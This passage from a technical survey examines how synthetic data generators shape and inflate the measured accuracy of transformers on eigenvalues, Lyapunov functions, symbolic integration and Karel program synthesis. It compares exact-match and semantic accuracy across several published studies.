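In the 2022 study, Charton compared seven families of 5 × 5 matrices with different eigenvalue distributions. The default generator produces a semicircular distribution. The Laplace family has more very large and very small eigenvalues. The families in the last two columns below have only positive eigenvalues.

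| Trained on | Semicircle | Laplace | Positive semicircle | Marchenko–Pastur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 100% | 39% | 1% | 0% |
| Uniform | 93% | 70% | 92% | 2% |
| Laplace | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Positive semicircle | 0% | 4% | 100% | 20% |

The network trained on semicircle matrices and the one trained on Laplace matrices both score 100% on held-out semicircle matrices. Only a test on problems from a different generator, called generator shift, shows that the semicircle-trained network learned a method limited to its own family. The Laplace results are also evidence against memorisation. Only about 0.4% of 8 × 8 Laplace matrices have all positive eigenvalues, but a network trained on Laplace matrices of this size scored between 97% and 100% on the three positive families.

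*A Theory of Diversity for Random Matrices* (2026) gives a condition for training matrices to be varied enough. Transformers trained to solve sampled systems of linear equations generalise to arbitrary systems exactly when the only matrices that commute with every member of a set built from the training distribution are multiples of the identity. Training on diagonal matrices alone fails this condition, because diagonal matrices all commute with one another.

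### Later work on stability and control

Two of the three researchers behind the feedback experiment later took on a harder stability problem. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers to write a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases as a system evolves and so proves that the system is stable. The system *x*₀′ = −*x*₀, *x*₁′ = −*x*₁ has the Lyapunov function *ax*₀² + *bx*₁² for any positive *a* and *b*, so matching one recorded function would be a poor test of correctness. They therefore checked outputs with an external verifier instead of comparing them with a reference.

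Alfarano and colleagues' main generator works backwards from a random Lyapunov function to a system, which could leave clues to the answer in the problem. One version put the length of the function's gradient into the equations, from which a network could have recovered it, so they changed the construction. They then tested the network on systems from a forward generator. With 50 attempts per system, accuracy was 100% on the kind of problem the network was trained on, 73% on forward-generated systems with known Lyapunov functions, and 35% on a set made for barrier functions, which meet a slightly weaker condition.

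Alfarano and colleagues argue that a network that had only learned to invert its generator would score close to zero on the forward sets. The 73% score supports their argument, although it would be useful here too to compare it with a fixed guess, such as the sum of the squared variables. Adding 300 barrier examples to a million training problems raised the 35% score to 89%. So few examples could hardly have taught the whole task. The network probably already had most of the necessary ability and needed to adapt it to the new kind of problem.

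*FISolver* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also generates problems backwards and checks answers symbolically. Its network is trained to find first integrals, quantities that stay constant as a system evolves. The training data includes some forward-generated examples because the backward generator underrepresents some kinds of equation. Training also uses a reward that depends on edit distance, the number of symbol changes needed to turn one string into another. If the recorded answer is *x*² + *y*², this reward penalises 2*x*² + 2*y*², which is also correct. The network can therefore learn the generator's way of writing answers, even when the final test accepts any correct answer.

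*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose only the form of a Lyapunov function and a conventional optimisation method to find the coefficients, so the model never has to reproduce recorded numbers.

Feedback controllers can be given a graded score instead of a pass or fail. In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer to imitate the optimal controller for many linear systems, meaning the one with the lowest total cost of deviations and control effort. None of 9,675 simulated runs on 28 systems became unstable, but that alone is modest evidence, since some of the systems, such as a damped oscillator, would normally settle without any control. The cost is more informative, because a controller that did nothing would pass the stability test on the damped oscillator but would usually have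 a cost noticeably above the optimum. The transformer's median cost was 0.022% above the optimum on systems from training, and 0.19% above it on new systems after brief extra training.

A transformer trained to imitate a good controller can still fail if its data generator leaves out states that the transformer later reaches. In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026), a transformer learns to balance a pole on a moving cart from recordings of expert controllers. Its actions differ slightly from the expert's, but the pole stays up. The recordings include random disturbances near the balance point, so they show how the expert recovers. A transformer trained on recordings without disturbances fails on more than 90% of test systems, because its small errors lead to states that the undisturbed expert never visited.

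## Case: symbolic integrals and differential equations

A function has only one integral, apart from an added constant, so a solver has little choice of answer. Lample and Charton trained transformers that found the integral for up to 99.7% of new problems from the generator used in training. The same networks often failed on integrals from a generator not used in training. A solver can therefore be almost always correct on its own test set and still depend heavily on the kinds of problems its generator produces.

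### Three ways to make a solved integral

The forward generator, which integrates random functions with the algebra package SymPy, and the backward generator, which differentiates them, each leave out part of the subject. Forward data contain only functions that SymPy can integrate. Backward data almost never contain a simple problem like *x*³ sin(*x*), because its integral is

−*x*³ cos(*x*) + 3*x*² sin(*x*) + 6*x* cos(*x*) − 6 sin(*x*),

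and the generator would have to sample this whole expression, with the right numbers, by luck.

A third generator uses integration by parts. It samples two functions *F* and *G* and differentiates them to get *f* and *g*. If the data already contain the integral of *fG*, the generator obtains a new one from

∫*Fg* = *FG* − ∫*fG*.

For example, if *F* = *x* and *G* = sin(*x*), then *f* = 1 and *g* = cos(*x*). The integral of *fG* = sin(*x*) is −cos(*x*), so the integral of *Fg* = *x* cos(*x*) is *x* sin(*x*) + cos(*x*). The generator adds this pair to the data and can use it to find further integrals.

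Each method leaves its own pattern of lengths, shown here in tokens.

| Generator | Average problem | Average answer | Longest problem | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 19 | 50 | 69 | 508 |
| Backward | 70 | 21 | 450 | 75 |
| By parts | 18 | 26 | 226 | 206 |

Lample and Charton also built differential equations from their solutions. The generator picks a function with an arbitrary constant *c*, such as *y* = *x* log(*c*/*x*), and solves for the constant, which gives *c* = *x*e^(*y*/*x*). Since *c* does not change with *x*, the derivative of the right-hand side must be zero. After simplification this becomes *xy*′ − *y* + *x* = 0. The generator records this equation as the problem and *x* log(*c*/*x*) as the reference solution. Second-order equations, which also contain *y*″, start from a function with two constants. Like backward integrals, these data pair long problems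 with short answers. First-order equations average 124 tokens and their solutions 23, while second-order equations average 149 tokens and their solutions 24.

### Checking an answer by substitution

Lample and Charton check integrals by differentiating them, and solutions to differential equations by substituting them for *y*. The equation *xy*′ − *y* + *x* = 0 shows why this is better than comparing answers with the reference. Three correct answers are:

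- *x* log(*c*/*x*), the reference solution
- *x* log(*c*) − *x* log(*x*)
- *cx* − *x* log(*x*)

The second is the reference rewritten with the rule for the logarithm of a quotient, so algebra software can confirm that the two are equal. The third has *c* where the second has log(*c*). It describes the same family of solutions as the reference, although the two aren't equal for the same value of *c*. Substitution confirms that it solves the equation. Its derivative is *y*′ = *c* − log(*x*) − 1, so *xy*′ = *cx* − *x* log(*x*) − *x*, and subtracting *y* and adding *x* leaves zero. A string comparison would accept one of the three answers, a test for equality with the reference would accept two, and substitution accepts all three.

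For another equation, 162*x* log(*x*) *y*′ + 2*y*³ log(*x*)² − 81*y* log(*x*) + 81*y* = 0, the network's ten most probable answers are all correct and all look different. Its first choice is

*y* = 9√*x* √(1/log(*x*)) / √(*c* + 2*x*).

Other answers merge the square roots or move the logarithm, and the tenth has *c* + 1 in place of *c*. Lample and Charton find the network's ability to produce equivalent expressions "very intriguing", since they had not trained it to do so. Likelihood training may explain part of this ability, if the generator's simplification software merges roots in some recorded answers and leaves them separate in others.

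#### No exact-match accuracy to compare

Lample and Charton report no exact-match accuracy for their main results, so readers cannot compute the gap or the accuracy among non-matching answers. Their software does measure exact matches during training, when it compares outputs only with the recorded solutions because checking them properly takes too long, according to the documentation of the code release, *PyTorch original implementation of Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*. If the recorded solution to *y*″ + *y* = 0 is *a*₀ cos(*x*) + *a*₁ sin(*x*), the software counts the equivalent *a*₀ sin(*x*) + *a*₁ cos(*x*) as wrong. The training command in the documentation also uses this score to choose which version of the network to save, which may favour versions that write answers in the generator's style.

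A gap between exact-match and semantic accuracy would mean less for integrals than for logical formulas. Two correct integrals of the same function can differ at most in notation and by a constant, so a large gap would mainly show that the network writes its answers differently from the generator.

#### Chance level

Blind guessing almost never works for integrals, because any fixed answer is the integral of only one function. It works more often for differential equations, because *y* = 0 satisfies every equation in which each term contains *y* or one of its derivatives. These include the equation above with ten correct answers, and four of the five differential equations that Lample and Charton give as examples.

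The substitution test, as described, would accept *y* = 0 whenever it satisfies the equation, even though it is not the general solution. There is no sign that the network used this shortcut, since its training answers and all ten of its printed answers contain arbitrary constants. But the share of test equations that *y* = 0 satisfies would be a useful baseline for the scores on differential equations.

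### Accuracy on another generator's integrals

Lample and Charton tested four networks on integrals from all three generators. The scores below count a problem as solved if any of 50 candidate answers is correct.

| Trained on | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
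| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The backward-trained network solves almost every backward problem but fails on functions as simple as *x*⁵ sin(*x*). As in temporal logic, accuracy on problems from the training generator is a poor predictor of accuracy on problems from another generator.

Lample and Charton attribute the failures to length. In backward data the integral is usually shorter than the problem, so a network trained on it learns that integration shortens expressions. In forward data the integral is usually longer, and a network trained on it learns the opposite. If they are right, the length pattern is a problem artefact.

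Results in the code release, which come from slightly different data and use ten candidates, suggest that length change is not the whole explanation. A network trained only on by-parts data solved 85.5% of backward problems, while a forward-trained network solved 16.1%. Both had trained mostly on short problems with longer answers, so both should have done badly if the direction of the length change were the main obstacle.

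The forward-trained network may have done poorly on backward problems partly because they were too long. Its longest training problem had 69 tokens, while the by-parts data include problems of up to 226. The average backward problem is longer than 69 tokens, so the network often had to process positions that were absent from its training data. Unfamiliar positions alone sharply reduced accuracy on long temporal logic formulas. Testing the forward-trained network only on short backward problems would help show how much length contributed.

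Training on all three generators raises every score to at least 94.3%. Lample and Charton therefore attribute the failures to the training data and not to a basic inability to generalise. Barket, England and Gerhard (2023), in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, object that the combined data may simply teach the network both sets of patterns. The table cannot settle this, because it includes no test of the network trained on all three generators on data from an unfamiliar one.

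#### Integrals that SymPy could not find

The forward-trained network also solved some integrals that SymPy could not, although SymPy had supplied all its training answers. One of them is

*x*² (tan²(*x*) + 1) + 2*x* tan(*x*) + 1,

whose integral is *x*² tan(*x*) + *x*. A network that had only learned to reproduce SymPy's behaviour, including its failures, would not have found this. It must have picked up some relation between functions and their integrals that holds beyond SymPy's reach.

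Lample and Charton give several such examples but no count. SymPy still solves more backward problems overall, 30% against the network's 17.2%. Apparently, the network had learned some real calculus but could apply it mainly to problems resembling its training data.

### Fifty candidates for one problem

Semantic accuracy rises when a solver gets more attempts. Lample and Charton report the following scores for 1, 10 and 50 candidates from beam search.

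| Problems | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals, forward | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Integrals, backward | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| First-order equations | 77.6% | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| Second-order equations | 43.0% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

The last column fairly measures the network and the checker together, but it overstates what the network has learned. A guesser that is right 3% of the time would solve 78% of problems with 50 independent attempts. Extra beam candidates usually help less than independent attempts because they are often variants of one another, but any baseline should still get as many attempts as the network.

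A single attempt can also understate what a network has learned. Suppose it spreads 60% of its probability evenly over ten ways of writing a correct answer and gives 10% to one wrong answer. Each correct form gets only 6%, so the wrong answer is the most probable output, although correct answers are more probable in total. Lample and Charton suggest that beam search matters more for second-order equations because they have more equivalent solutions.

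The network beats Mathematica, a commercial algebra system, only with enough candidates. Mathematica solved 61.6% of 500 second-order equations. The network solved 40.8% of them with one candidate and 81.0% with 50.

Using several networks has a similar effect. Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, trained eight networks on a smaller set of integrals. The best one solved 98.80% of 2,425 test problems. Counting a problem as solved if any of the eight solved it raised this to 99.79%, or 24 more problems.

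### Test problems that differ only in their constants

Lample and Charton removed test problems that also appeared in the training data, but only if they were identical. A network that has trained on *x* cos(2*x*) may therefore meet *x* cos(3*x*) in the test. Their integrals are

*x* sin(2*x*)/2 + cos(2*x*)/4 and *x* sin(3*x*)/3 + cos(3*x*)/9,

so the network can reuse the form of the answer and only has to change the numbers.

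In a later update to *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* (2019), Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues measured how common such near-duplicates are. They replaced every constant with the same symbol, ignored signs and looked for each test example in the training data. They found no match for 75% of backward, 35% of forward and 24% of by-parts test examples.

This overlap makes the test sets less independent than they appear, but it can explain only a small part of the high scores. A released forward-trained network solved 97.2% of forward problems with ten candidates. Even if all its failures fell among the 35% of examples without a near-duplicate, it would still have solved about 92% of those. The same calculation gives about 97% for by-parts data and over 99% for backward data.

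A looser definition of similarity would increase the measured overlap and weaken this argument. For example, two problems that differ by one added term do not count as near-duplicates here.

In their own experiments on simplifying polynomials, Piotrowski and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of test problems were training problems with the variables renamed. Removing them lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

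### Davis's objections to the comparison with Mathematica

Lample and Charton reported that their network also outperformed Mathematica on integrals. On 500 backward problems, the network solved 98.4% with one candidate. Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. Maple solved 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. More time would have raised Mathematica's score to at most 86.2%, even if it had solved every problem on which it timed out.

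Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called this impressive but objected to the choice of test problems. The average backward problem has 70 tokens, and its integral has about 21. The comparison therefore shows that the network is very good at finding short integrals for very long expressions. Davis considers these problems a special class that the developers of algebra systems had little reason to prioritise. Forward problems would have been unfair to the network, because an algebra system had already solved all of them.

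Davis also pointed out a possible artefact that Lample and Charton had not tested for. The derivative of *f*(*g*(*h*(*x*))) is a product of three factors:

*h*′(*x*) · *g*′(*h*(*x*)) · *f*′(*g*(*h*(*x*))).

The factors can appear in six orders, but differentiation software will probably always use the same one. The order could help the network work out *f*, *g* and *h*. Test problems from the same generator would contain the same clue. Shuffling the factors would show whether the network depends on their order, as mirrored formulas did for propositional logic.

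Other kinds of problem are missing from the data altogether. For example, sin²(*z*) + cos²(*z*) equals 1 whatever *z* is, so its integral is *x* even if *z* is a complicated function of *x*, but the generators would almost never produce such a problem. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify its input and would not have solved it. Davis thought this would be easy to fix by adding simplification software. The data also contain no sums of a typical forward problem and a typical backward one.

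His last objection concerns problems with no answer. Most long random functions have no integral that ordinary functions can express. Mathematica would usually return no answer for these or run out of time, but the network always outputs something. Semantic accuracy does not penalise this, because every test problem has a known solution. A checker can reject the wrong answers, but only if it can determine whether two long expressions are equal, which no algorithm can do in every case.

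Davis concluded that the network does not understand integrals and has only gained a feeling for what they look like. He ran no experiments, so the weaknesses he identified are untested.

### Small changes to solved problems

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested Lample and Charton's released network trained on all three generators. This network had scored between 95.6% and 99.6% on the original test sets with ten candidates per problem. They gave it simple functions with coefficients from 1 to 100, and then changed or combined problems it had already solved.

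| Test problems | Failures, 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ ln(*k*₂*x*) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *k*₁*x*⁴² | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| *k*₁ cos(*k*₂*x*) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| A solved validation problem times a constant | 16.3% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Sum of two solved validation problems | 15.0% | 14.5% | 6.8% |
| Sum of four solved validation problems | 79.2% | 69.0% | 52.5% |
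| Sum of two solved powers of *x* | 84.9% | 72.4% | 70.8% |

The network seems to have learned the form of the answer better than the arithmetic. The integral of *k*₁ ln(*k*₂*x*) is *k*₁*x*(ln(*k*₂*x*) − 1), so the network only has to copy the coefficients into the right places, and it never failed. For *k*₁ cos(*k*₂*x*), it has to divide one coefficient by the other. It integrated 30 cos(39*x*) correctly, but for 17 cos(83*x*) it answered sin(83*x*)/17 instead of 17 sin(83*x*)/83, a mistake it would not make if it had learned the general rule.

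The sums test whether the network applies another rule, that the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. The network correctly integrated *x*²⁰⁹ and *x*⁷⁶⁴ separately, but for their sum it wrote only *x*²⁰⁵/205. Such large exponents are rare in the training data, so this example alone is weak evidence. Sums of validation problems are a fairer test, because Welleck and colleagues used short problems and kept the sums within the range of lengths in the training data. With one candidate answer per problem, the network solved 85% of sums of two problems but 21% of sums of four.

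Welleck and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes problems and keeps the ones the network gets wrong. It found failures on problems nearly identical to ones the network solved. The network integrated 2*x*⁴² + 21 correctly, but its answer for 2*x*⁴² + 22 simplifies to 2*x*(*x*⁴² + 469)/43, in which the 469 should be 473. For the integral of the constant −104, the network gave *x*² + 2*x* − (*x* + 25)², which simplifies to −48*x* − 625 instead of −104*x*.

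The network also failed more often on longer problems from the training generator. With one candidate answer per problem, it failed on 1.6% of problems with 1 to 15 operators, the range used in training, 10.7% of those with 20 operators, and 59.2% of those with 35.

#### Do more candidates fix the failures?

Extra candidates hide some of these weaknesses. With one candidate, the network failed on almost half of the *k*₁*x*⁴² problems, but with 50 it solved them all, because the correct answer was in the list but often not at the top.

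Welleck and colleagues examined whether beam search was missing answers to which the network gave higher probability. On simple functions where none of 500 candidates was correct, the network gave its first choice an average probability of about 0.94. The 500 candidates together covered over 99% of the probability, so a better search could only have found answers with very low probability. Among failures with one candidate on forward validation problems, the network gave the reference solution a lower probability than its own wrong answer in 91.6% of cases.

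Checking more candidates also takes longer. For 3,000 sums of powers, the checker took about five minutes with one candidate per problem and over two hours with 50.

Most of the failure rates are probably too low, because Welleck and colleagues usually counted an answer as correct when the checker timed out, the opposite of Omar's rule for timed logic. But SymPy can also fail to recognise a correct answer, which would raise the rates. To limit this, they left out problems with hyperbolic functions, which SymPy simplifies poorly.

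Their explanation is that even millions of examples cover each type of problem thinly, while the test set is skewed toward the same lengths and numbers that the generator produces most often. Many different rules therefore fit the training data, and the model may not learn the simple one that works everywhere.

### Later generators and other uses of networks

Pretraining on human languages may help. *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!* (2021) reports that a model pretrained this way handled a change between the forward, backward and by-parts generators better than Lample and Charton's model did. Both models did best on mainly trigonometric problems and worst on polynomials. Polynomials are among the easiest functions to integrate by rule, so this also suggests that neither model had learned a general method.

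Barket and colleagues (2023) changed the generator, basing it on the Risch algorithm, which decides whether a function has an elementary integral, meaning one built from ordinary functions such as powers, logarithms and exponentials. For certain fractions, a theorem gives the exact condition for such an integral to exist. Their generator builds fractions that meet this condition, so it doesn't need to sample functions and discard those without an elementary integral. Adjustable settings control the lengths of problems and answers, which avoids the fixed length patterns of forward and backward data. But the method covers only functions built with logarithms and exponentials and leaves out roots.

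The same team developed a second method based on Liouville's theorem, which says that any elementary integral of a function *f* has the form

∫*f* = *v*₀ + *c*₁ log(*v*₁) + … + *c*ₘ log(*v*ₘ),

where the *v*'s are functions of the same kind as *f* and the *c*'s are constants. Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, report that it keeps the strengths of earlier generators and overcomes some of their problems.

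Problems that people have collected offer a more independent test. Maple's developers maintain a suite of 47,745 integration examples, partly drawn from users' bug reports and requests. Barket and colleagues found 8,174 examples in which both the function and its integral are elementary. A collection for Rubi, a rule-based integration program, contains 72,000 problems, many from textbooks and papers. Both collections are too small to train a large network but large enough to test one on problems its generator did not make.

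Barket and colleagues also propose using a network to choose which of Maple's 11 integration methods to try first, while Maple does the integration. Maple otherwise tries the methods in a fixed order. *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines* (2024) and *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) pursue this approach. A network that has learned patterns specific to its generator may then choose a slow or unsuitable method, but it does not write the integral itself.

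## Case: programs for the Karel robot

Differentiating a proposed integral shows whether it is correct, but testing a program on a few examples does not, because two programs can produce the same output on every example and behave differently on other inputs. The semantic accuracy of a network that writes programs therefore depends on how thoroughly the checker tests its programs. Experiments with Karel, the robot language described earlier, show how much difference this makes.

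### Writing a program from five examples

A Karel program controls a robot on a grid with sides of 2 to 16 cells. Each cell is empty, contains a wall or holds some markers. The robot can move one cell forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker or put one down. A program has no variables, but it can combine these five actions with "if", "while" and "repeat", and can test whether the way is clear or whether the robot's cell contains markers.

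The network receives five pairs of grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after an unknown program has run, and the network has to write a program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. To make training data, Bunel and colleagues sampled about a million random programs and ran each one on random grids. Their generator discarded programs with no visible effect and programs with pointless steps, such as a left turn straight after a right turn. For each remaining program it kept six pairs of grids, five for the network to read and one for testing.

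In the Karel results below, *S* is the share of outputs that give the right result on all six grids. Bunel and colleagues call this generalization accuracy.

### Two programs for one example

Bunel and colleagues illustrate program aliasing with two short programs that have the same loop body:

- repeat 4 times: put marker, move, turn left
- while no markers present: put marker, move, turn left

On an empty grid, both programs lead the robot around a square of four cells and leave a marker in each. After four iterations the robot is back in its starting cell, which now contains a marker, so the "while" loop stops too and the final grids are identical. If the generator recorded the "repeat" program, likelihood training penalises the network for writing the "while" program.

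The two programs are not equivalent, though. If the starting cell already contains a marker, the "repeat" program still sends the robot around the square, but the "while" program does nothing. An example with such a grid would distinguish them. A program that passes the tests without matching the reference may therefore behave the same as the reference, or it may behave differently in cases the examples don't cover.

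### Passing six tests is not equivalence

So *S* on six grids is an upper bound on the share of outputs that behave like the reference on every grid. Suppose a wrong program fits the five given examples and agrees with the reference on 90% of other grids. It would pass a sixth test nine times in ten, but 95 further tests only about once in 22,000 tries. A program that agrees on 99% of grids would still pass all 95 about 38% of the time, so even a long test leaves some errors undetected.

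*Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counted a program as functionally equivalent to the reference if it gave the right result on 100 examples, made up of the five given ones and 95 new ones. On average, five examples exercised 86.6% of the branches in a reference program, and all 100 exercised 97.6%. The usual sixth example raised coverage only to 88.0%, so it adds very little to the test.

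Huang and colleagues retrained the network of Bunel and colleagues and scored it with the longer test.

| Results | Examples in test | *E* | Share passing | Gap | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunel and colleagues | 6 | 39.9% | 71.9% | 32.0 points | 53% |
| Huang and colleagues | 100 | 41.2% | 48.5% | 7.4 points | 13% |

The comparison is inexact because Huang and colleagues kept the version of the network with the best exact-match accuracy, which may have reduced its correctness. But the difference is so large that many of the non-matching programs in the original result probably pass six tests and fail on other grids. If so, the 32-point gap greatly overstates how often the network produces a different program that does the same job.

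The choice of examples also affects *E*. When Huang and colleagues trained the same network on data with randomly chosen grids, instead of grids chosen to exercise the program's branches, *E* fell from 41.2% to 29.4%. More programs fit less informative examples, so it is harder to pick the recorded one.

A search can change the gap even further. In a related task, a network guides a search for short programs that process lists of integers. When the search stopped at the first program that fitted the five examples, *E* was 32.8%, and 80.3% of the programs passed all 100 tests. When the search continued until it reached the recorded program, both scores were 81.2%. Changing only the stopping rule thus removed a gap of 47 points. The second rule is possible only in an experiment, since a user who already had the recorded program would not need the search.

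### Rewarding correct programs

Besides likelihood training, Bunel and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of any program that earns a reward. For each problem, the quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

Σ *p*(program | examples) × *R*(program),

where the sum runs over all programs, and *R* is 1 if the program passes all six tests and 0 otherwise.

A made-up example shows why this can lower *E*. Suppose a network gives the recorded program a probability of 0.4, a correct variant 0.3, and wrong programs a combined 0.3. The expected reward is 0.7. If training changes these probabilities to 0.1, 0.9 and 0, the expected reward rises to 1, but the network's most probable program is now the variant, which does not match the recorded program. The same change would worsen the objective in likelihood training, because the recorded program has become less probable.

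There are far too many programs to compute the whole sum, so Bunel and colleagues approximated it in several ways. The simplest method estimates it from programs drawn at random from the network. Another takes the 64 most probable programs from a beam search and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. A variant of the beam method rewards diversity by maximising the chance that at least one of five programs drawn from the beam is correct. This chance is 97% even when half the probability is on wrong programs, so concentrating on a single answer adds little. The last method also gives a bonus to programs that finish in fewer steps.

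All the reinforcement learning runs started from a network that had already had likelihood training. Bunel and colleagues could not get high scores by starting from scratch. The results on the full data set were as follows.

| Training objective | *E* | *S* | Gap | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the recorded program | 39.94% | 71.91% | 31.97 points | 53% |
| Reward, random samples | 34.74% | 68.39% | 33.65 points | 52% |
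| Reward, beam | 8.21% | 75.72% | 67.51 points | 74% |
| Reward, beam with diversity | 31.25% | 76.20% | 44.95 points | 65% |
| Reward, beam with diversity and speed | 32.17% | 77.12% | 44.95 points | 66% |

With the basic beam method, *S* rose by about four points while *E* fell from 40% to 8%, so the gap more than doubled. When Bunel and colleagues inspected the outputs, they found that the network's top candidates had become variations of one program, differing only in steps that cancel out, such as a left turn followed by a right turn, or four left turns in a row. This explains the wider gap more simply than the idea that this network understood Karel far better than the original one, which is what we would conclude if we took the gap as a measure of learned semantics.

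Padding of this kind passes every test, so the reward does not penalize it. But the generator discards programs with pointless steps, so a padded program can almost never match a reference. Deleting these steps before comparing the strings would show how much of the 67-point gap comes from padding and how much from programs that solve the problem differently. The diversity objective restored most of the lost matches even without the bonus for speed.

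Reinforcement learning can also raise *E*. On a reduced data set of 10,000 examples, the basic beam method raised *E* from 8.9% to 17.6% and *S* from 12.6% to 25.3%. The likelihood-trained network was so weak that learning to write more correct programs also produced more exact matches. The random-sample method scored zero on both measures.

Rewarding correctness also seems to have changed how the network ranked its candidates more than the range of problems it could solve. When only the top candidate counted, the basic beam method scored 75.7% and likelihood training 71.9%. When any of 50 candidates could count, likelihood training was ahead, with 86.4% to 83.5%.

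Many developers now train language models on mathematics and code by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO*, the 2025 paper whose polynomial generator appears earlier, takes a similar approach, combining reinforcement learning with beam search. This training puts less pressure on a network to match the generator's style, so the gap between its exact-match and semantic accuracy is not directly comparable with the gap for a network trained only on recorded answers.

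#### Replacing the recorded programs

Another approach is to keep likelihood training and improve the reference programs. Chen, Song and Tian (2021), in *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a network on random programs in a small subset of C. The network rarely reproduced the reference programs, even for problems in its training set, but many of its outputs passed the tests and were more concise. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced a reference program with the network's output whenever it passed every test, then trained again on the revised data. This improved performance, especially with smaller training sets.

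They did the same with Karel and found that programs without loops or conditionals could solve nearly half the problems. Random generation had apparently made many references more complicated than necessary. Alternatively, the few test grids may have been too similar to show why a loop was needed. In either case, a low *E* partly reflects the quality of the references, and replacing them would change *E* even if the network's outputs stayed the same.

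### The same programs on new grids

Shin and colleagues retrained the likelihood-trained network and got an *S* of 73.5% on the usual test set. They then drew new grids for the same test programs. Grid size, the share of cells with walls, the share with markers and the number of markers per cell varied evenly over wide ranges. They discarded any set of grids that crashed the program or left one of its branches unused. On this test, *S* fell to 27.9%.

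Shin and colleagues report no exact-match scores for these experiments, so the gap between exact match and *S* can't be calculated. The fall in *S* is informative by itself, because the network had to find the same programs as before and only the grids describing them had changed.

To find the cause, they made narrower test sets with fixed shares of walls and markers. They also retrained the network on the original programs with evenly varied grids. The table gives *S* for both networks.

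| Cells with markers | Cells with walls | Original network, 1 to 9 markers equally likely | Original network, mostly 8 or 9 markers | Retrained network, mostly 8 or 9 markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.04% | 69.0% |
| 65% | 25% | 3.0% | 0.08% | 62.8% |
| 25% | 65% | 13.3% | 6.6% | 68.1% |
| 5% | 85% | 12.9% | 13.0% | 80.2% |

The number of markers per cell mattered most. A Karel program can only test whether a cell contains markers, so nine markers have the same effect on an "if" or a "while" as one. A network that had fully learned the language would not fail because cells held more markers. The retrained network solved most of the same problems, which rules out a lack of information in the new grids as the cause of the failures.

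The grid encoding may explain part of the failure. Bunel and colleagues give each marker count from one to ten its own input channel. If large piles are rare in training, the network has little opportunity to learn what their channels mean, and nothing in the encoding connects nine markers with one. Unfamiliar positions in long temporal logic formulas caused a similar problem.

Networks trained on one narrow set of grids solved 60% to 70% of problems of the same kind, but usually did very badly on problems with other kinds of grids. This resembles the cross-generator results for integrals.

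### Programs that the generator left out

Shin and colleagues also changed the programs while keeping the grids close to the usual ones. The original network solved 0.64% of problems whose program had a "while" loop inside another, and 2.23% of those with one inside an "if". Such programs were rare in its training data, but they are also among the hardest to infer from examples, so the low scores alone do not prove that the network had learned the generator's habits.

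Programs made only of actions give much clearer evidence, because they should be easy. The network scored 99.24% on the action-only programs in the usual test set. Shin and colleagues then made new action-only programs by listing every sequence of the five actions, or by sampling 500 sequences for greater lengths. Each new program came with ten sets of examples. They later trained another network with 20,000 extra action-only programs of each length from 1 to 20.

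| Actions in program | Share of possible programs containing a "move" | *S*, original network | *S*, with extra programs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 36% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 59% | 52.9% | 61.7% |
| 6 | 74% | 66.9% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 83% | 73.1% | 78.1% |

The original network did worst on the shortest programs, which should be the simplest. Shin and colleagues traced this to the original training and test sets, where every program had at least two actions and at least one "move".

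The second column of the table supports this explanation. Longer random programs are more likely to contain a "move", and at every length the original network's accuracy is slightly below the share of programs that contain one. A network that solved most programs with a "move" and almost none without one would produce this pattern.

The last column fits this explanation less well. After training on 20,000 one-action programs, the new network still solved only 20% of the one-action problems, up from 16%. There are only five different one-action programs and 50 such problems, so this means ten correct answers instead of eight. If the missing programs had been the only cause, the extra training should have helped far more. Shin and colleagues say the data sets may also differ in ways they did not find.

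### Evening out the training data

Their general remedy is to choose a feature of the problems, such as program length or depth of nesting, and make its values equally common in the training data. The original generator keeps running, but a filter discards some of its output. If *p*(*x*) is the share of generated problems whose feature has the value *x*, and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the share of the rarest value, the filter keeps a problem with probability

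(*p*ₘᵢₙ + *ε*) / (*p*(*x*) + *ε*).

Raising the small number *ε* speeds up generation but makes the data less even. Suppose 2% of generated programs have nested loops. With *ε* = 0, the filter keeps every nested program and about 2% of the others, so each kind makes up half of the final data. On average, the generator has to produce 25 programs for each one kept. With *ε* = 0.025, the filter keeps about 4.5% of the programs without nesting. Nested programs then make up 31% of the data, and the generator has to produce about 16 programs for each one kept.

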